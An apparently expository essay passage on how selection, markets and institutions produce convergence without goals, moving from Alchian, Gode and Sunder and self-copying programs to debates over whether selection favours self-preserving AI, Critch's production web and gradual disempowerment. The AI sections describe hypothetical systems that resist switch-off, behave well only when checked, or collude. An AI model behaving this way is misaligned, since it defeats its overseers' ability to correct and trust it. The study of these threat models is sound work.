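Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Someone who knows which one can predict where the traffic will soon be without knowing anything about the travellers. If the petrol is moved to a different road, travellers stranded there can start driving again, and the traffic shifts although nobody has changed route.

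He applies the same reasoning to wages. If wages rise, every employer may truthfully say in a survey that she has not changed the size of her workforce. But firms that already use fewer workers per machine now have a cost advantage, so more of them survive. The average number of workers per machine therefore falls among surviving firms, as the economist predicts, even though no firm has changed its own workforce.

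Selection can produce convergence even in a population with inconsistent goals. One business owner may want to ruin a rival, another may want to give her son a job, and a third may make every decision by tossing a coin. After ten hard years, the businesses still trading will all have covered their costs, so they will have converged on solvency regardless of what their owners were trying to do.

However, elimination can only preserve actions that someone has tried. If no traveller happens to take the road with petrol, the traffic stops. Alchian therefore thinks the actions people actually try matter more than the best possible actions. He also warns against treating survival as proof of skill, using an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Suppose two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its scores are level again. After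 ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A hundred-year-old firm may also have survived by luck, and we cannot tell without knowing how many firms started.

Alchian showed that economists can make predictions without assuming motives, but he did not believe that managers act at random, so he added some motives to his account. In it, firms copy whatever the successful ones seem to have in common, such as a customary markup, and a firm that copies badly may improve by accident. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists admire Alchian's article for reviving their approach, while mainstream economists regard it as a powerful defence of the assumption that firms maximise. Alchian's argument does not fully support the mainstream reading, because firms that only break even can survive for as long as their competitors do no better.

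The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made a related argument about states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No government above states protects them, so those that neglect their own security suffer for it, and balances of power form whether or not anyone aims at a balance. If three states have strengths of 5, 4 and 3, the two weaker ones may ally because each fears conquest. Their combined strength of 7 then checks the strongest state, although each ally would have been willing to dominate the others. Waltz assumes that states want to survive, however, so his argument relies more on goals than Alchian's does. Selection should also be weaker among states than among firms, since states disappear much less often.

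### A small difference in growth

Alchian's travellers only drop out. Where members can also grow or multiply, a slight advantage is enough to transform a population, given time. Take 1,000 members, of which ten belong to a type that grows by 5 per cent a round and the other 990 to a type that grows by 2 per cent. The fast growers begin at 1 per cent of the population, and the ratio of fast to slow rises each round by a factor of 1.05/1.02, or about 1.029. The two types are level when

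(1.05/1.02)^t = 99, which gives t = ln 99 / ln(1.05/1.02) ≈ 158.5.

The fast type's share therefore passes half in round 159. It is only about 4 per cent after 50 rounds and 15 per cent after 100, but reaches 77 per cent by round 200. No member needs to aim at growth. The fast type could be a strain of bacteria, a chain letter, or a family shop that puts its takings back into stock out of habit.

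Evolutionary biologists describe such changes with the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, w is how much each member grows, and a bar marks an average. The first term measures whether members with more of the trait grow faster. The second measures how much the trait changes when it is passed on. If we set z to 1 for fast growers and 0 for the rest, and assume perfect inheritance, the second term is zero and the fast type's share p changes each round by p(1 − p) × 0.03/w̄. That is 0.03 percentage points when p is 1 per cent and 0.7 points when p is one half. Selection works slowly on a rare trait because there is little variation for it to act on.

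The example depends on four conditions. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave versions of the first three as the requirements for natural selection, and the fourth determines how much selection can achieve.

- Variation: if all 1,000 members grew by 5 per cent, the population would grow faster but its composition would stay the same.
- Inheritance: if every new member had a 1 per cent chance of being a fast grower, whatever its parent was, the fast type would stay at about 1 per cent.
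- Differential success: growth has to go with the type. If members grew faster or slower purely by luck, with fresh luck each round, neither type would gain on average.
- Time: if circumstances changed after 100 rounds so that the two growth rates swapped, the fast type would fall from 15 per cent back to 1 per cent by round 200.

Even when all four hold, selection doesn't necessarily increase the population's total resources. If nothing limits growth, the 1,000 members become about 46,000 by round 159. If there is room for only 1,000, and each member is equally likely to lose its place to crowding regardless of type, the total stays at 1,000, but the shares change exactly as they would without the limit, and the fast growers still end up with most of the space.

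Selection also favours whatever makes a type spread, which may not be on Bostrom's list. A bacterium that stores a large reserve of sugar can lose out to one that stores less and divides sooner. The reserve is an advantage only if the food supply fails often enough. So we cannot predict that selection will favour gathering resources without knowing something about the environment, much as Gallow and Tarsney found that we cannot predict an agent's choices without knowing something about its desires.

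### Scarcity without selection

Limited resources can produce a pattern even when nobody fails or multiplies. The economist Gary Becker argued in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962) that people who choose at random will still buy less of something, on average, when its price goes up. If a shopper divides £12 between bread and milk at random, with every division equally likely, she spends an average of £6 on bread. That buys six loaves at £1 each, or three at £2. A shopper with fixed habits may also have to buy less. If she always buys eight loaves, she can afford them at £1 each, but at £2 they would cost £16, which is more than her £12.

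The budget alone produces this pattern, though an observer could easily conclude that these shoppers were weighing up prices. Selection plays no part, because the effect appears on the first day and all the shoppers return the next week. Nothing accumulates either, so scarcity by itself produces orderly behaviour but not population-level convergence.

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the human traders in an experimental auction with programs that made random bids and offers. The programs neither learned nor sought profit. The researchers imposed one rule, that no program could pay more for an item than it was worth to that program or sell an item for less than it cost. With this rule, allocative efficiency, which is the traders' total gain as a share of the largest possible gain, came close to 100 per cent.

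A market of four traders shows how this can happen. One buyer values an item at £10 and another at £3, while one seller can supply it for £2 and another for £9. The largest possible gain is £8, from a single trade between the £10 buyer and the £2 seller. In each round, each buyer bids a random amount between zero and their value, and each seller asks a random amount between their cost and £12. If the highest bid is at least as high as the lowest ask, those two traders make a trade and leave the market.

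The £10 buyer usually makes the highest bid and the £2 seller usually asks the lowest price, so they trade first about 97 per cent of the time. The other two then cannot trade without a loss, so the market stops at the best possible result. If we drop the rule and let everyone name any price up to £12, the £3 buyer and the £9 seller eventually trade as well, which reduces the total gain by £6. The table shows expected efficiency for this small market, not for the published experiment.

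| Version of the four-trader market | Expected efficiency |
|---|---|
| Budget rule, with new random prices until no more trades are possible | 98% |
| No budget rule, with new random prices until everyone has traded | 25% |
| Budget rule, but each trader names only one price | 32% |

The last row reflects a weakness that later work found in the original design. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes the assumption that traders keep drawing fresh prices, and finds that refusing to trade at a loss is then no longer enough for an efficient market. Traders who learn do much better than random ones in that setting, although learning makes the market slightly less efficient when traders do draw fresh prices. Sunder (2022) likewise says in *Importance of Being Intelligent* that some market outcomes depend on traders' intelligence and others do not.

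Gode and Sunder concluded that a market can turn individual irrationality into aggregate rationality. It is less clear that their traders have no goals. In an ordinary auction, only a buyer's own preferences stop her from paying more for a painting than it is worth to her. A program that always obeys the budget rule behaves as if it at least preferred breaking even to making a loss. So the experiment shows that a population can collect nearly all the available gains without anyone trying to make a profit, but the rule prevents losses that traders' preferences would normally prevent.

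### Programs that copy themselves

In the growth example, the fast growers were there from the start. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) investigated whether a type that spreads could arise by itself in a population where nothing was growing or copying.

They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random characters. In the programming language they used most, only ten of the 256 possible characters are instructions. In each round, they paired the programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as a single program and then separated the halves. The instructions can copy or alter characters anywhere along the joined pair, so a program can overwrite its partner or itself. The researchers did not score or reward the programs, and they never added or removed any.

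Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. The researchers examined one that runs in a loop and copies one of its own characters onto its partner at each pass. It writes the copy backwards, but the program reads the same in both directions, so the copy matches the original.

Several comparisons helped to show where the copiers came from:

| Kind of run | Rounds | Runs with a takeover |
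|---|---|---|
| Random start, with occasional random mutations | 16,000 | 40% |
| Random start, no mutations, fixed order of pairings | 16,000 | about 50% |
| Random start, with occasional random mutations | 128 | 0.3% |
| As above, plus one self-copying program written by hand | 128 | 22% |

The short runs suggest that a random start hardly ever contains a successful copier. The seeded runs show that even a working copier usually fails at first. When it is the second half of a pair, its partner's code runs first and may destroy it. A lone fast grower in any population faces a similar risk. The calculation with 5 and 2 per cent leaves out this risk because it assumes steady growth.

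Agüera y Arcas and colleagues inferred that the copiers arose mainly because programs modified one another, not from random starting material or mutation. Some of the same researchers have since revised this conclusion. The 2024 experiments detected copiers by measuring how well the memory compressed, since memory filled with many copies of the same thing compresses much more. That method detects a takeover but misses copiers that appear and then die out. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, instead ran individual programs with random partners over several generations and measured how much of each program survived.

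Knierim and colleagues had to test an average of about 5 million programs from an interacting population to find the first copier, compared with 29 million strings of random characters. When they drew half of the characters from the instructions, they needed only 450,000 strings. Randomly mutating existing programs could also beat interaction if they tuned it in a similar way, but took hundreds of millions of programs without the tuning. Interaction is therefore not an unusually good way to find copiers, but copiers need it to spread, because a program that never meets another has nothing to copy itself onto. When the researchers limited how far programs could assemble copied pieces into longer ones, copiers still appeared but did not take over. Of the four conditions, chance can supply variation, and interaction supplies inheritance and differential success.

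Whether copiers appear depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single character can copy itself, copiers took over within 1,000 rounds in nearly every run. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, no copier appeared even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ copier that the 2024 team could write by hand was 60 characters long, and a modified version of the language that allowed a 25-character copier also produced none. When the team planted a copier in either version, however, copiers often took over quickly, so selection could work in SUBLEQ once a copier existed.

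So the experiment had no explicit measure of success, but its designers chose a world in which copying is easy. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) similarly notes that the rules for running the programs stay fixed even as the programs change. It contrasts this with Nils Barricelli's work on self-copying structures, in which the rules of interaction were themselves the object of study. Still, earlier researchers had often started with a self-copying program they wrote themselves, as Thomas Ray did in his simulation Tierra. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) places the 2024 experiment in a smaller group of studies, including John Koza's with random programs, in which self-copying appeared without anyone designing it.

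These are the clearest examples of population-level convergence among members without goals. The programs that remain are good at persisting and expanding, though none of them values anything. Better methods can also spread among them. When the 2024 team ran random programs on a simulated Z80, a 1970s microprocessor, the first copiers to spread wrote to memory in a roundabout way. Later copiers that used the chip's built-in copying instructions replaced them. Bostrom's list also includes better technology, but here it spread because the programs that had it left more copies.

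The amount of memory never changed, though. Every copy overwrote something else, so one kind of program gained space only as others lost it.

### Would selection favour self-preserving AI systems?

Some philosophers think this route to convergence deserves more attention than Bostrom's. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Maarten Boudry says that instrumental convergence is a weak and speculative argument about AI, but that selection is a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, both in nature and in computers. One can therefore reject all of Omohundro's and Bostrom's claims about an agent's reasons and still expect a population of AI systems to seek survival and influence.

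*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), argues for that expectation. Companies and armed forces will use many different AI agents, which supplies variation. Developers will base new agents on ones that did well. Imitating a competitor's design also counts as inheritance, which requires only that each version resemble earlier ones. Some agents will spread more widely than others, as Chrome did when users left Internet Explorer for it and Microsoft later built a browser on the same foundations. How far selection goes depends on the number of generations, and a generation of AI systems might last only minutes.

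Hendrycks then argues that selection will tend to favour selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. An agent can be selfish in this sense without intending to be. Lions that kill the cubs of rival males are selfish because they leave more offspring than lions that don't.

In one of his examples, one agent is instructed never to break the law and another is instructed not to get caught. The second has more options and can do better even if it rarely uses the extra ones. If an undetected crime would win one contract in every hundred, the lawful agent wins 99 contracts for every 100 that the other wins. If businesses adopted each kind in proportion to its results, agents of the second kind would go from 1 per cent of the population to more than half in 458 rounds. That would take 458 years if each round lasted a year, but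 less than eight hours if each lasted a minute.

Part of his argument relies on goals, since he expects many agents to preserve themselves for the same reason as Omohundro's chess robot. But selection could also favour self-preservation in agents that never reason about it, because an agent that is hard to switch off will last longer, other things being equal.

His definition of selfishness is also very broad. He often counts an AI as selfish when it takes over a task and leaves someone without a job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts AI systems that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable ones. This breadth makes it easier to believe that selection favours selfish systems, but it makes the conclusion less alarming, because software can replace a worker, as a spreadsheet might replace a bookkeeper, without being a step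 towards an AI that resists being switched off.

An early response, Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), criticised Hendrycks for offering verbal arguments where evolutionary biologists and economists would use a model. Even the simple model of two growth rates shows why that matters, because its outcome depends on the gap between 5 and 2 per cent, which people may be able to change. If designers find and withdraw 3 per cent of the fast growers each round, the type's growth factor falls to 1.05 × 0.97 = 1.0185, or 1.85 per cent growth per round. The type then grows more slowly than the rest and never takes over.

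In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Simon Friederich give the most detailed reply. They accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions but point out that these are minimal, and that populations that meet them can differ greatly in how closely their evolution resembles evolution in the wild. Domesticated animals also vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of offspring. If a dog breeder keeps only the calmest puppies from each litter, the competition is ruthless but produces calm dogs. By the same reasoning, a fiercely competitive market should produce obedient AI systems if customers want obedience.

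They add that AI development differs from ordinary natural selection in other ways. Engineers borrow ideas across companies, so a successful trait does not stay in one line of descent. They can also redesign a system from scratch instead of making small changes and waiting to see which survive. Most importantly, they can foresee some of the consequences of a change before anyone uses the system.

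How reassuring this is depends on what the designers can see. A breeder can tell whether a puppy bites, but designers may not be able to tell whether a system is useful, and Hendrycks lists appearing useful, as well as being useful, among the traits that might spread. Consider 1,000 systems, of which 900 are helpful, 90 openly put their own survival first, and 10 do so only when nobody is checking. Removing the 90 obvious cases makes the population much safer for now. But if the hidden ones then grow by 5 per cent a round and the helpful ones by 2 per cent, the hidden ones will make up more than half the population in round 156. To prevent this, the designers would have to find a way to tell the hidden ones from the helpful ones, or remove whatever makes the hidden ones grow faster.

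The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that today's language models lack the built-in preferences that natural selection gave living things. An animal that dislikes bitterness will spit out a poisonous berry without having to understand the danger. Its dislike stands in for natural selection, which would otherwise have killed it. On Heylighen's account, organisms have many such preferences because they must constantly maintain themselves, whereas language models produce answers for people and take their goals from a user's prompt. He concludes that the models have no drive of their own to survive or compete.

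This is a reasonable account of how the systems differ from animals, but it does not rule out future selection among them. Animals' ancestors did not begin with preferences either. If a system's behaviour came to affect whether it was copied, selection could gradually produce something like the animal's dislike of bitterness. A population that starts without goals may therefore acquire them, though whether behaviour with that origin is instrumental is a separate question.

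The two sides largely agree about the case where people lose control of copying. Boudry and Friederich accept that superintelligent systems that reproduced without human supervision and competed freely would pose a grave danger. In *Evolvable AI*, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standard of success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They recommend that people keep central and absolute control over the reproduction of AI systems, according to a summary by HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network.

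According to the same summary, AI systems could pass on what they have learned and improve by design, without waiting for a useful mutation. Müller and his colleagues think this increases the danger because evolution could go much faster. Boudry and Friederich argue that directed change makes a process less like natural selection and its results less likely to be selfish. Both views can be right, because deliberate design speeds up change in whatever direction the designer prefers. It therefore matters a great deal whether the designer is a person or one of the AI systems.

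Even when people approve every copy that is made, they control only their own systems. If nine AI companies withdraw any system that resists being switched off and a tenth does not, customers may still move to the tenth because its products are cheaper. Each company would be selecting for what it wanted, but selection among the companies would push the population toward systems that resist being switched off.

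## Institutions that expand although nobody in them wants it

An institution can also expand without selection, because of how its offices and rules interact. The finance office that based Ana, Ben and Chloe's budget on the previous year's overrun was a small example. In larger institutions, thousands of people each handle their own immediate tasks, and the institution as a whole has no agreed goal.

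### Choices looking for problems

Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, studied organisations whose preferences are inconsistent and ill-defined, such as universities. Their members don't fully understand how the organisation works, and take part in its decisions only some of the time. In the model, problems, solutions, people and occasions for deciding arrive more or less independently, and the outcome depends on which of them happen to meet, whereas in the usual picture of a decision someone notices a problem, compares solutions and picks the best. The paper calls each occasion for a decision a "garbage can", into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time.

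The three researchers turned this into a computer simulation with ten choices, ten decision-makers and 20 problems, running for 20 periods. The decision-makers have no preference about the result, and each puts her effort into whichever available choice is closest to completion. Problems attach to choices in much the same way. The organisation makes a choice once the effort spent on it covers the total effort required by the problems attached to it.

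Suppose a university is deciding whether to hire a lecturer, and people keep bringing up parking and the timetable. Each problem needs 2.2 units of effort, so the decision needs 4.4, but the staff have spent only 3. Then a decision about a new building comes up, and both problems move to it. The hiring decision now has no problems attached, so the university hires the lecturer without having solved either one. Cohen and colleagues call this a decision by flight. An organisation can also decide by oversight, making a choice quickly before any problem attaches to it.

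They ran 324 simulations, varying the workload, the distribution of effort, and the rules about which people and problems could reach which choices. On average, the organisation made nine of its ten choices but left 12.3 of its 20 problems unsolved. A lack of resources doesn't fully explain this, because 45 per cent of choices solved nothing even under the lightest workload, when the organisation had three times the effort it needed.

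The model shows only that an organisation can keep making decisions without agreed goals. Under one arrangement, the simulated organisation made almost every decision but solved almost no problems. The model does not predict growth, because the same ten people have the same energy throughout, and it does not test survival, because the organisation cannot close. It does predict some patterns. For example, problems that arrive early are more likely to get solved, and important choices are less likely to solve problems than unimportant ones.

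To get growth, we have to add a rule about resources. Suppose a funder increases the staff by 1 per cent for each problem left unsolved at the end of the year. With 12.3 unsolved problems every year, the organisation would double in size in about six years, though nobody in it had asked for more staff. Extra staff might solve more of the problems and slow the growth, but the results for light workloads suggest that some would remain. The funder's rule causes the expansion, and it continues to apply because muddled decisions leave problems unsolved each year.

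### When a rule becomes an end in itself

The sociologist Robert Merton described a different way for organisations to lose sight of their purposes in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). An organisation needs reliable officials, so it trains them to follow rules strictly and rewards them with promotions and pensions. The officials come to value the rules for their own sake and apply them even where this defeats the rules' purpose. Merton called this the displacement of goals. An instrumental goal becomes a final one, as curiosity did in Arbital's example.

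One of his cases is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Richard Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because his time in Antarctica on Byrd's American expedition had interrupted the required five years of continuous residence in the United States.

Displaced goals can make people act alike even if they disagree about the purpose of their work. A clerk who wants more immigration and a clerk who wants less may both ask an applicant for the same form. However, this better explains why procedures persist than why institutions grow, because a rule that limits spending can become an end in itself as easily as one that increases it. Displaced goals lead to expansion only when the rule rewards it, as when a hospital measures good care by its number of patients. In Merton's account, somebody also still wants the rule, even if its current results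 are unwanted.

### The production web

AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) moves from single organisations to whole economies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up, and it doesn't much matter who walks in front. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person to stay away. Critch's collaborator Thomas Krendl Gilbert, commenting online as tkgilbert, adds that roles such as producer and consumer explain these processes better than the choices of particular firms.

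Unlike the walkers, the participants in Critch's main example do not share a goal. He tells several versions of a story in which a "production web" of automated companies leads to human extinction. The table lists the main links in the story.

| Link | What happens | If participants act differently |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Firms adopt software that runs a company better than its managers do | A firm that keeps its managers falls behind |
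| Engineering | One firm develops software that upgrades the management software | Automating engineers before managers leads to the same result |
| Trade | Automated firms in construction, materials and utilities come to need nothing from outside | An outsider that refuses to deal with them loses the business |
| Banking | The firms adopt digital currencies because banks are too slow | If some banks automate, the firms use those |
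| Regulation | Governments lose track of what the firms are doing | Countries with strict rules relax them or lose significance |

Meanwhile, people get plenty of cheap goods, which makes harm hard to prove under competition law based on consumer welfare. By the time people are sure the companies threaten them, they depend on the companies' factories, which are also well defended. The companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

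Critch describes competitive pressure as a control loop, which brings a process back on course after a disturbance. Suppose ten firms are the same size and nine of them automate. The tenth refuses on principle and loses a fifth of its remaining sales to the others each year. After ten years, its market share has fallen from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. Automated firms then hold about 99 per cent of the market, compared with the 100 per cent they would have held if the tenth had automated too.

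The calculation would be quite different if the tenth firm were the only one that could make an essential part. tkgilbert suggests looking at monopolies, regulation and unions because participants are not always replaceable.

This process overlaps somewhat with selection, since automated firms take customers from the others, as Alchian would expect. But Critch's firms also adopt the software because they fear falling behind, so they can converge before any of them goes out of business. Even firms that strongly dislike automation may adopt it.

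Some processes of this kind don't accumulate resources. In another of Critch's stories, two countries each threaten to annihilate the other if attacked, and a false alarm starts a war that kills everyone. The result is the same whether machines retaliate automatically or people retaliate on the machines' advice. Critch thinks some agent-agnostic processes are beneficial, such as a well-designed market in which private regulators compete to reduce the risks of AI.

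### Would the owners let it happen?

Some readers objected that the production web depends on an ordinary design failure that goes unstated. If each firm's software did what its shareholders wanted, they saw no reason for it to maximise production and stop passing on the benefits. An automated chief executive could foresee the danger and would presumably tell the board.

Critch replied with a more detailed version. At first, the board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct its decisions. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the program to act without them. The program warns that it will serve the board less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement. The owners have the same kind of problem as the people in the valley, who all wanted a road and did not pay for one.

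Critch also doubts that alignment is all or nothing, because small losses can compound. If every decision preserved 99.99 per cent of what the owners cared about, 10,000 successive decisions would preserve about 37 per cent. This assumes that nobody corrects the losses along the way. The board might have corrected them, but it has cancelled its meetings.

Another disagreement is over how much of a competitive disadvantage it is to want something other than growth. One critic accepts that competition makes firms produce and save a great deal, but points out that this does not settle what people do with the proceeds, and that supporting human life might take only a tiny share of them. Critch agrees that the disadvantage is small in the long run. However, he expects that in the early stages, entities that plan only to acquire more resources will outcompete those that want the resources for something,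 in which case resource acquisition would spread without serving any further goal.

Suppose two firms of equal size each earn 10 per cent a year. One reinvests everything, and the other spends 1 per cent of its earnings on what its owners want and reinvests the rest. After a century, the second firm still has nearly 48 per cent of their combined wealth. If it spent half its earnings instead, it would have less than 1 per cent. Critch's conclusion therefore holds only if serving human ends takes a large share of earnings, or if a small early lead lets one firm seize what the other has.

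### Economy, culture and state

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extend this kind of argument to culture and the state, and call the danger "gradual disempowerment". People control institutions explicitly by voting and by choosing what to buy. Institutions have also served people because they could not function without human labour and thought. AI that replaces these could weaken both kinds of influence without any system seizing power.

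Workers have influence over the economy because employers lose money when they leave. A general strike stops most of a country's production if people do 80 per cent of the work, but is only a nuisance if they do 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, people without other income would also have less to spend, so firms would have less reason to make what they want.

States depend on people too. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. That reason weakens if the government's revenue comes from AI companies instead. If machines also do the policing, the government no longer has to worry that its police will refuse an order.

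Culture depends on people to create it and pass it on, which limits how far it can go against their interests. AI systems could take over much of this work. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, warned in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin that a culture passed from machine to machine could drift in anti-human directions.

The three changes can reinforce one another. A government that relies on AI companies for revenue has a reason not to restrict them, so the companies automate more of the economy. If AI also shapes what people read and believe, people may find it harder to organise against the companies or the government. Today, people can use their influence over one institution to correct another, for example by voting to tax a company or going on strike against a government. Kulveit and colleagues expect these remedies to weaken together.

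Firms and states could go on expanding while the wishes of the people in them mattered less and less, without anyone wanting that outcome. An employer wants lower costs, a minister wants revenue and a viewer wants a good film. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of human influence would be global and permanent and could plausibly lead to extinction. The step from lost influence to extinction is the weakest part of the argument, because people can lose their power and still be well looked after, as many pets are.

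### Personal representatives

If each person had an AI aligned with them, these AIs might solve the problem by negotiating on everyone's behalf. People often fail to organise because it takes too much time, but an AI representative could look for agreements all day. Even AI systems that were not designed to cooperate could help design better ones and tell their users where current trends were leading.

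*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that giving each person a loyal AI representative would help only at the margin, because states and companies pursue goals of their own. For illustration, the essay assigns 60 per cent of the world's agency to individuals, 20 per cent to companies and 20 per cent to states. If representatives triple each individual's influence, but AI multiplies that of companies and states by six because they have more money and data, the individuals' share falls to about 43 per cent, even though every representative is loyal. Individuals' share would grow only if AI helped them more than it helped organisations. It might, since millions of separate people have more trouble coordinating than a company does and so could gain more from AI's help.

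Good advice may not be enough either. In a discussion of the idea, one participant imagines a wise AI that tells its user people are losing control and the solution is a massive reform of government, but then says it can't advise on how to destabilise a government.

Coordination between aligned agents can also harm everyone else. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) describe agents that each pursue their assigned goal faithfully but together end up colluding, for example by dividing up a market at customers' expense. Checking each agent separately would not reveal the problem. The paper proposes explicit rules, monitoring, rewards and sanctions to make compliance each agent's best option.

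A fine shows how this might work. If a pricing program can gain £10 by colluding but has a 30 per cent chance of incurring a £40 fine, the expected fine is £12, so collusion no longer pays. The fine can work even if the program isn't designed to protect customers, but it requires a regulator that cares about them or at least answers to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that to become less likely.

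### Owners and voters

Wiblin objects more directly that if people own all the AI systems, they also own the profits, so they need not lose income as a group. Taxes or widely held shares could spread the money to those who have only their labour to sell.

This is a strong reply to the claim that people would become poor, but a weaker one to the claim that they would lose control. A company can raise its share price without benefiting its shareholders. Suppose a woman owns shares worth £10,000, and the company raises their price by 2 per cent by polluting the river beside her house. She gains £200 but might easily pay £500 to have the clean river back. Her ownership also depends on the state continuing to enforce it, so she cannot rely on her shares alone if the state no longer needs her.

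*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad at all, since people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI could do better and even increase people's effective control. The essay guesses that this kind of disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also asks why people could not deal with the problems as they emerged.

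Whether people could force a change depends on how early they act. Suppose their ability to do so starts at 100 and falls by 10 per cent a year, while the effort required starts at 20 and rises by 15 per cent a year. After six years, their ability is 53 and the effort required is 46. After seven, their ability is 48 and the effort required is 53. Waiting for clear evidence would be reasonable if it arrived in year three, but by year eight they could no longer force the change. No one has measured either rate. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes the problem as potentially very important in its profile *Gradual disempowerment*, but acknowledges disagreement about how serious it is and uncertainty about what anyone could do.

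Another reply is that this is ordinary market failure under a new name. Critch largely agrees. He calls the production web a bargaining failure and wants more research on how companies and countries could agree to slow down. Economists already know several remedies for such failures, including taxes, regulation and treaties.

The usual remedies for market failure work partly because the offender needs people. A factory that poisons a river needs workers, customers and a permit, and withholding any of these can stop it. Companies and bureaucracies have long been able to act against the interests of the people in them, but they have had to keep enough of those people healthy and willing to work. Automation could remove that limit. "Market failure" is therefore a fair name for how the process would start, but it doesn't describe how easily people could stop it.

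### Resistance, and countries that choose differently

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual disempowerment is unlikely to unfold as described, because its proponents include feedback that makes it worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People notice what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička points out that the people losing work to AI are often highly skilled and may organise better than earlier workers did. Unions in the creative industries have already gone on strike for rules on the use of AI.

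Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Their example is better evidence that people will resist than that resistance will succeed. He also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a bloc in its defence, so the conflict could lead to either more automation or less. Kulveit and colleagues say little about revolt and assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. Jedlička reasonably objects that this takes the outcome of the conflict for granted.

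His history of railways bears on Critch's claim that particular participants hardly matter. Britain settled a commercial dispute over track width with a single law, the Gauge Act of 1846. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty incompatible ones. Both events had a lasting effect on track width, but railways expanded under the old gauges as well as the new. Individual decisions can therefore shape how an industry grows without determining whether it grows.

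Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread in the same way everywhere. He thinks the European Union's worker protections may help it absorb job losses, and that the Chinese government's control over its economy may let it restrict how companies use AI. The United States has relied more on voluntary measures. In Critch's story, competition gradually removes such differences, because strict countries either relax their rules or fall behind. That seems more likely for a small country that depends on exports than for a large one that trades mostly internally and can keep foreign competitors out.

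## The case that inconsistent goals weaken convergence

Coalitions, selection and interlocking institutions can all lead a population to gather resources even though its members disagree. A sceptic can answer that disagreement more often hinders this. Someone with several conflicting concerns stops pursuing any one means before it crowds out their other concerns, and people who want opposite things may undo each other's work.

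### Many values and no overall measure

Heylighen uses biology to make this case for single agents. On his account, natural selection gave animals many separate preferences rather than one overall measure of success to maximise. These preferences arose at different times and respond to different situations. They often conflict, and which one guides behaviour depends on the context. For example, a hungry man eats without restraint, but when he is less hungry he remembers that he wants to lose weight.

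Heylighen regards this inconsistency as an advantage, because each preference limits how far the agent pursues the others. He draws on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who thought that achieving a goal means keeping many connected quantities within acceptable limits rather than maximizing one. A gardener who wants moist soil, for example, turns off the tap before the roots rot. Bostrom's agent kept counting its 32 paperclips because it had no better use for its resources, whereas an agent with many concerns nearly always has one.

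Heylighen also doubts that any agent could plan for very broad instrumental goals. A chess player who has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30^60, or roughly 4 × 10^88, possible sequences, and the real world is far less tidy than chess. An agent that set out to eliminate every obstacle to making paperclips would have to plan for an endless list of hazards, including hurricanes, termites, rust and burrowing rodents, and its remedies would interfere with one another. For example, replacing wood with metal prevents termite damage but allows rust. Heylighen concludes that an intelligent agent needs many built-in values to decide which possibilities deserve attention, and that an agent with one overriding goal would be unable to decide.

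This is a good argument against expecting an agent to remove every obstacle, but an agent can seek resources without trying to do that. Not knowing which obstacles will arise is even a reason to hold resources that would help with most of them. Suppose a farmer faces five kinds of damage, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of happening in a given year and each costing £5,000 to repair. Instead of making five separate plans, she can keep £5,000 in the bank, which would pay for all the repairs in about 92 per cent of years.

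Having more goals can also give an agent more uses for the same means. A woman who wants only a £10,000 boat can stop saving when she has £10,000. If she also wants a new roof and a degree for her son, she may need £50,000. She won't neglect her son to pay for his degree, so her other concerns limit what she will do to get the money, but they also increase the amount she wants.

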